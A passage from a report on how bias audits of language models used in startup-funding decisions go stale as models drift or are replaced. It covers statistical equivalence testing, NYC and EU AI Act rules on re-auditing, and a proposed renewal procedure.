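| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| University in China | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in the UK | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

A joint test of all nine effects found that the pattern had changed over the year (F(9, 35) = 3.29, p = 0.005).

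It is much less certain which effects changed. If every response counts as separate evidence, the fall in the university premium is significant even after a correction for testing nine effects (p = 0.029). But an auditor usually wants to draw conclusions about founders with other names too, which means counting the 36 names as separate evidence instead of the 5,400 responses. The p-value is then 0.084 before the correction and 0.585 after it, and none of the other eight effects is significant after the correction either.

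No effect changed detectably over the following five weeks. Facchini notes that the university premium moved about ten times as far in the year as in the five weeks, but that ratio is unreliable because the five-week change was only 0.01. Judging by the width of the published intervals, sampling alone would typically make two runs of this size differ by about 0.04. The year's change of 0.10 is nearly three times what one would expect from chance, which is decent evidence of a change but much weaker than the factor of ten suggests.

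We can't tell from the answers alone whether version drift or product drift was the cause. Facchini also didn't log the served model's name in 2025, so the first column is reliable only if the test code requested the right model.

### When the provider replaces the model

For the other three providers, Facchini compared each 2025 model with the successor available in 2026. In joint tests, effects differed between the models in all three pairs, and also between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek's models differed most clearly on the university premium.

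| Advantage of founders from prestigious universities | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of founders funded | 7 percentage points | 33 percentage points |
| Average amount, funded founders only | €30,435 | €9,403 |
| Average amount, counting refusals as zero | €31,421 | €75,055 |

Across all founders, the funding gap between those from prestigious universities and the rest more than doubled with the new model. It funded about nine in ten founders from prestigious universities, up from about six in ten, while the share for the others stayed a little over half. An auditor who looked only at the amounts paid to funded founders would have reported that the gap had shrunk by more than two thirds. Auditors who keep a metric chosen to suit the old model can therefore miss the same bias in the new one.

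The choice of unit also affects whether a gap appears to have grown or shrunk. Between Mistral's two models, *d* rose from 0.23 to 0.51, while the gap in euros, which is what a founder would care about, fell slightly from 24,084 to 19,691. *d* rose because the new model's amounts varied much less, so a similar gap in euros was a larger number of standard deviations.

DeepSeek's, Google's and Mistral's successors were tested a year after the originals, so those comparisons can't separate the effect of replacing the model from the effect of time. Facchini ran both OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same day. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap was about twice as large (€24,987 against €12,966), but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

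### Where a property resides and who controls change

Facchini explains these results with a theory of "evidence anchoring", according to which how long an audit stays valid depends on whether the audited property is specific to one model or shared by a class of models, perhaps because they learned from similar data. It also depends on whether the organisation accountable for the system controls when the model changes.

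A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines decides when its audit expires. If it rents the model instead, the audit expires when the provider changes the model, and the company may not find out. Even if the audit found a bias that belongs to the whole class of models, and so persists through every update, it is no longer evidence of that bias in the changed model. Facchini proposes that auditors test a property across a provider's successive models, or that providers be required to keep versions stable, give notice of changes, and identify the responding model in every answer.

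The persistence half of the theory held up fairly well. In October, Facchini tested six pitches, each for a different kind of business, on six models. The university premium was positive in 35 of the 36 combinations and statistically clear in 33. All three unclear results came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The plan for this part, written before the data existed, predicted a positive premium in every combination. Strictly speaking, that prediction failed, because GPT-5.6 Sol showed no premium (−0.01) for a climate technology company.

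The study is a weaker test of the rest of the theory than it may appear. Facchini acknowledges developing the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data. It predicts only that effects will differ between versions, not in which direction, and with thousands of calls per model, almost any two models will show some difference. The study also covers only one of the four combinations of the theory's two conditions, a shared property in a rented model.

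A more basic difficulty in using the theory to plan audits is that the main evidence that a property belongs to a class of models is its persistence, so an auditor can't easily tell in advance which findings will last. GPT-4.1's preference for French names looked solid in 2025 but was gone a year later. Even for the university premium, testing the whole class supports the claim that these models favour founders from prestigious universities, but not a claim about how much, because the size of the premium varied fivefold between runs. A regulator who sets a numerical limit therefore still needs an up-to-date measurement of the current model.

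### What existing rules treat as a trigger

New York City uses an audit's age to decide whether it still counts. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows an employer to screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), sets out how to calculate bias. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio.

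The employer only has to notice that a year has passed, which makes the rule easy to follow and enforce. But neither the law nor the rules require a new audit when the tool changes. A tool with a new model is arguably a different tool that nobody has audited, but the rules don't say how much change that would take. Employers must publish the date they began using the tool, but they don't have to publish a version number.

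The rules also require auditors to use data from real applicants where there is enough of it, and this data can combine results from several model versions. Suppose a tool selects 50% of one group all year. It selects 48% of another group until the vendor replaces the model in July, and 36% afterwards, with equal numbers of applicants in each half of the year. The audit reports an impact ratio of 42/50 = 0.84, but the old model's ratio was 48/50 = 0.96 and the current model's is 36/50 = 0.72.

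Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a system will need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". As *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains, this is a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example.

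Schnurr discusses a recruitment tool whose vendor switches to a newer general-purpose model, which greatly changes the tool's accuracy. (The paper is part of a series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft.) Whether the switch counts as substantial depends on what the first assessment anticipated, so vendors have a reason to describe expected changes as broadly as they can. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial.

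The provider of the high-risk system has to notice the change. If another company made the modification and so became the provider under the Act, that company has to notice it instead. In either case, the underlying model may come from a different developer. If that developer changes the model without notice, the provider can't judge whether compliance is affected until it discovers the change and tests its effects. Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to the model behind such a system.

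The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning in use. Their changes don't count as substantial if the provider defined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration's predetermined change control plan is a similar idea for medical devices. Schnurr describes how such a plan can fail in a hospital. A program that scores patients' surgical risk receives a planned update and becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Two other programs, which advise on anaesthesia and watch for deterioration on the ward, take those scores as input. After the update, they may receive scores outside the range for which their makers validated them, although neither program has changed. A change plan should therefore list the systems that depend on the updated program's output and include tests of those systems.

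Other rules put the duty on the model's developer. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, but not the systems that other companies build on those models. Its signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, SB 53, requires developers to disclose substantial modifications, according to Ristea and Mavroudis. Disclosure would give auditors a date to start checking, but they would still have to work out which findings the modification affects.

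Ristea and Mavroudis argue that without reliable notice of model changes, auditors can only repeat the audit on a schedule or treat every answer as possibly coming from an uncertified system. Both options are burdensome. A quick check that can show an old finding still holds would considerably reduce the work of repeating audits.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Rerunning part of an audit and finding no significant change is not enough to show that the old results still apply. An ordinary significance test is based on the assumption that nothing has changed, and a small test rarely produces enough data to reject that assumption. A company that wanted to keep its certificate could therefore rerun as little of the audit as possible and truthfully report that it found no significant difference.

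An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Let *δ* be the true change in an effect since the audit. The auditor first chooses a margin Δ, the largest change that would not alter the audit's conclusions. The test then starts by assuming that the change is at least that large and tries to reject both possibilities:

*δ* ≤ −Δ and *δ* ≥ Δ.

If the auditor can reject, at the 5% level, both the hypothesis that the effect fell by at least Δ and the hypothesis that it rose by at least Δ, they can conclude that it has changed by less than Δ. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. A small sample gives a wide interval, so a company that collects too little data fails the test.

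Facchini tested GPT-4.1's one-year changes for equivalence, using a margin of 0.20. Four of the nine effects illustrate the four possible outcomes. The table shows the slightly wider 95% intervals, calculated by counting every response as separate evidence.

| Effect | Change in *d* | 95% interval | Significant change? | Shown to be within ±0.20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female founder | +0.05 | −0.02 to 0.12 | No | Yes |
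| Prestigious university | −0.10 | −0.17 to −0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| French name | −0.30 | −0.42 to −0.19 | Yes | No |
| Kurdish name | −0.11 | −0.22 to 0.01 | No | No |

The effect of a Kurdish name would cause the most trouble. The estimate fell by two thirds, but an ordinary test finds no significant change, so a careless auditor would carry the old figure over. The data are consistent with both no change and a drop larger than the margin. The university premium almost certainly changed, but by less than the margin, so an auditor can keep the old conclusion and update the figure.

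The result depends heavily on the margin. None of the nine effects passes at ±0.10. Facchini did not fix either margin in advance, which is acceptable in an exploratory study but not in an audit, where someone could choose the margin that gives the answer they prefer. The result also depends on the unit of evidence. If the unit is the 36 names, a rough calculation from Facchini's power figures puts the lower end of the university premium's 90% interval at about −0.21, so the premium would narrowly fail at ±0.20.

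An auditor can estimate the cost of the check beforehand. If half of the *n* calls in each run go to each group, the standard error of the change in *d* between two runs is about √(8/*n*). For an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when nothing has changed, the auditor needs roughly

*n* = 8 × (2.93/Δ)².

A margin of 0.20 requires about 1,700 calls per run, and a margin of 0.10 requires about 6,900. Comparing two of six origin groups takes three times as many, because each group receives only a sixth of the calls. These figures hold only if every response is independent evidence. If the conclusions have to apply to other names, the auditor needs to test more names, because more calls with the same names are no substitute.

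### A renewal procedure

The procedure below combines these tests with the methods for identifying a system and detecting changes. Most of the preparation has to happen during the original audit.

1. **Prepare.** Choose the findings that people will rely on, and set a margin for each in a unit that matters to them, such as euros or an impact ratio. Save a fixed regression set, meaning a small set of test items for later checks, with its prompts, code and scoring rules. Run it at least three times over several weeks to see how much the results vary on their own.
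2. **Classify the change.** Start when the provider announces something, when a monitor raises an alarm, or when a set period has passed without either.
3. **Run the regression set** on the current model. If the provider has replaced the old model but still offers it, run both on the same day.
4. **Compare** each change with the margin and with the variation seen in step 1.
5. **Decide** separately for each finding. Carry it over if the interval lies inside the margin. Repeat that part of the audit if the interval lies outside. If it straddles the edge, collect more data, and don't rely on the old finding in the meantime.

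The classification in step 2 determines how much the regression set can settle.

| What happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| The system has a new purpose or affects new groups of people | Audit whatever is new in full |
| The provider replaced the model or redirected its name | Repeat the audit; use the regression set to see where to look first |
| The provider announced new filters, defaults or serving software for the same model | Run the regression set and test directly whatever the change affects |
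| A monitor raised an alarm, or the set period ended without news | Run the regression set |

Passing a regression set isn't enough to approve a replacement model, because the set covers only the problems that the first auditors knew to look for. Repeating only part of an audit has a precedent in EU product law. According to Schnurr, the Commission's guide to product rules allows a new assessment to leave out tests of aspects that a modification does not affect.

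Facchini suggests running a new audit whenever the system fingerprint changes. This would be unworkable for OpenAI's models, because their fingerprints change constantly even under a pinned model name. A new fingerprint justifies at most a quick behavioural test.

### The procedure applied to five cases

Facchini's runs were far larger than a regression set needs to be, but they show what the decisions would be with a margin of ±0.20.

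| Case | What the comparison shows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, September to October 2026 | No detectable change; no effect moved by more than about 0.09 | Carry over |
| GPT-4.1, September 2025 to September 2026 | The overall pattern changed; five effects within the margin, four not shown to be | Partly repeat |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September to October 2026 | University premium up from 0.71 to 0.88 | Repeat |
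| GPT-5.6 Sol, September to October 2026 | University premium down from 0.34 to 0.17, but unstable within a single run | Establish a baseline first |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 to V4 Pro | Different model; the bias moved to the funding decision | Repeat in full |

In the first case, "no detectable change" would not be enough by itself. But if the five-week intervals are about as wide as the one-year ones, all nine changes fall within the margin, so the September results can still be used.

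For GPT-4.1 over the full year, the auditor could keep the conclusions about female founders, Latinx and Roma names, and British universities, and publish the new figure for the university premium. The effects of French, Han Chinese and Kurdish names need a new test with more names, because Facchini used only three per gender for each origin, and leaving out one name shifted some origin effects by as much as 0.19. The auditor also needs more calls to estimate the effect of a Chinese university.

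A year can be far too long to rely on an audit. Claude Fable 5.1's university premium roughly doubled in euros in five weeks, with the same model name, settings and test code, and the change remained significant after the strictest correction. The October run was odd in other ways too. Its first fifth took 48 minutes and the rest took 18, and the share of investments of exactly €420,000 rose from 4.7% to 28.2%. With one repeat per model, Facchini can't say whether this was a lasting change or ordinary variation. The auditor can stop relying on the September figure without knowing which it was. If the change was lasting, the figure is out of date, and if the model normally varies this much, one run was never enough to support it.

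GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer example of the second problem. Its premium halved in five weeks, but it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run. Facchini interprets this as instability rather than drift. An auditor should run this model on several days and report the range before anyone decides whether it has changed.

A company that still uses GPT-4.1 in December 2026 would gain little from repeating even part of the audit, since OpenAI will shut the snapshot down in January. It would do better to spend the money on a full audit of the successor.
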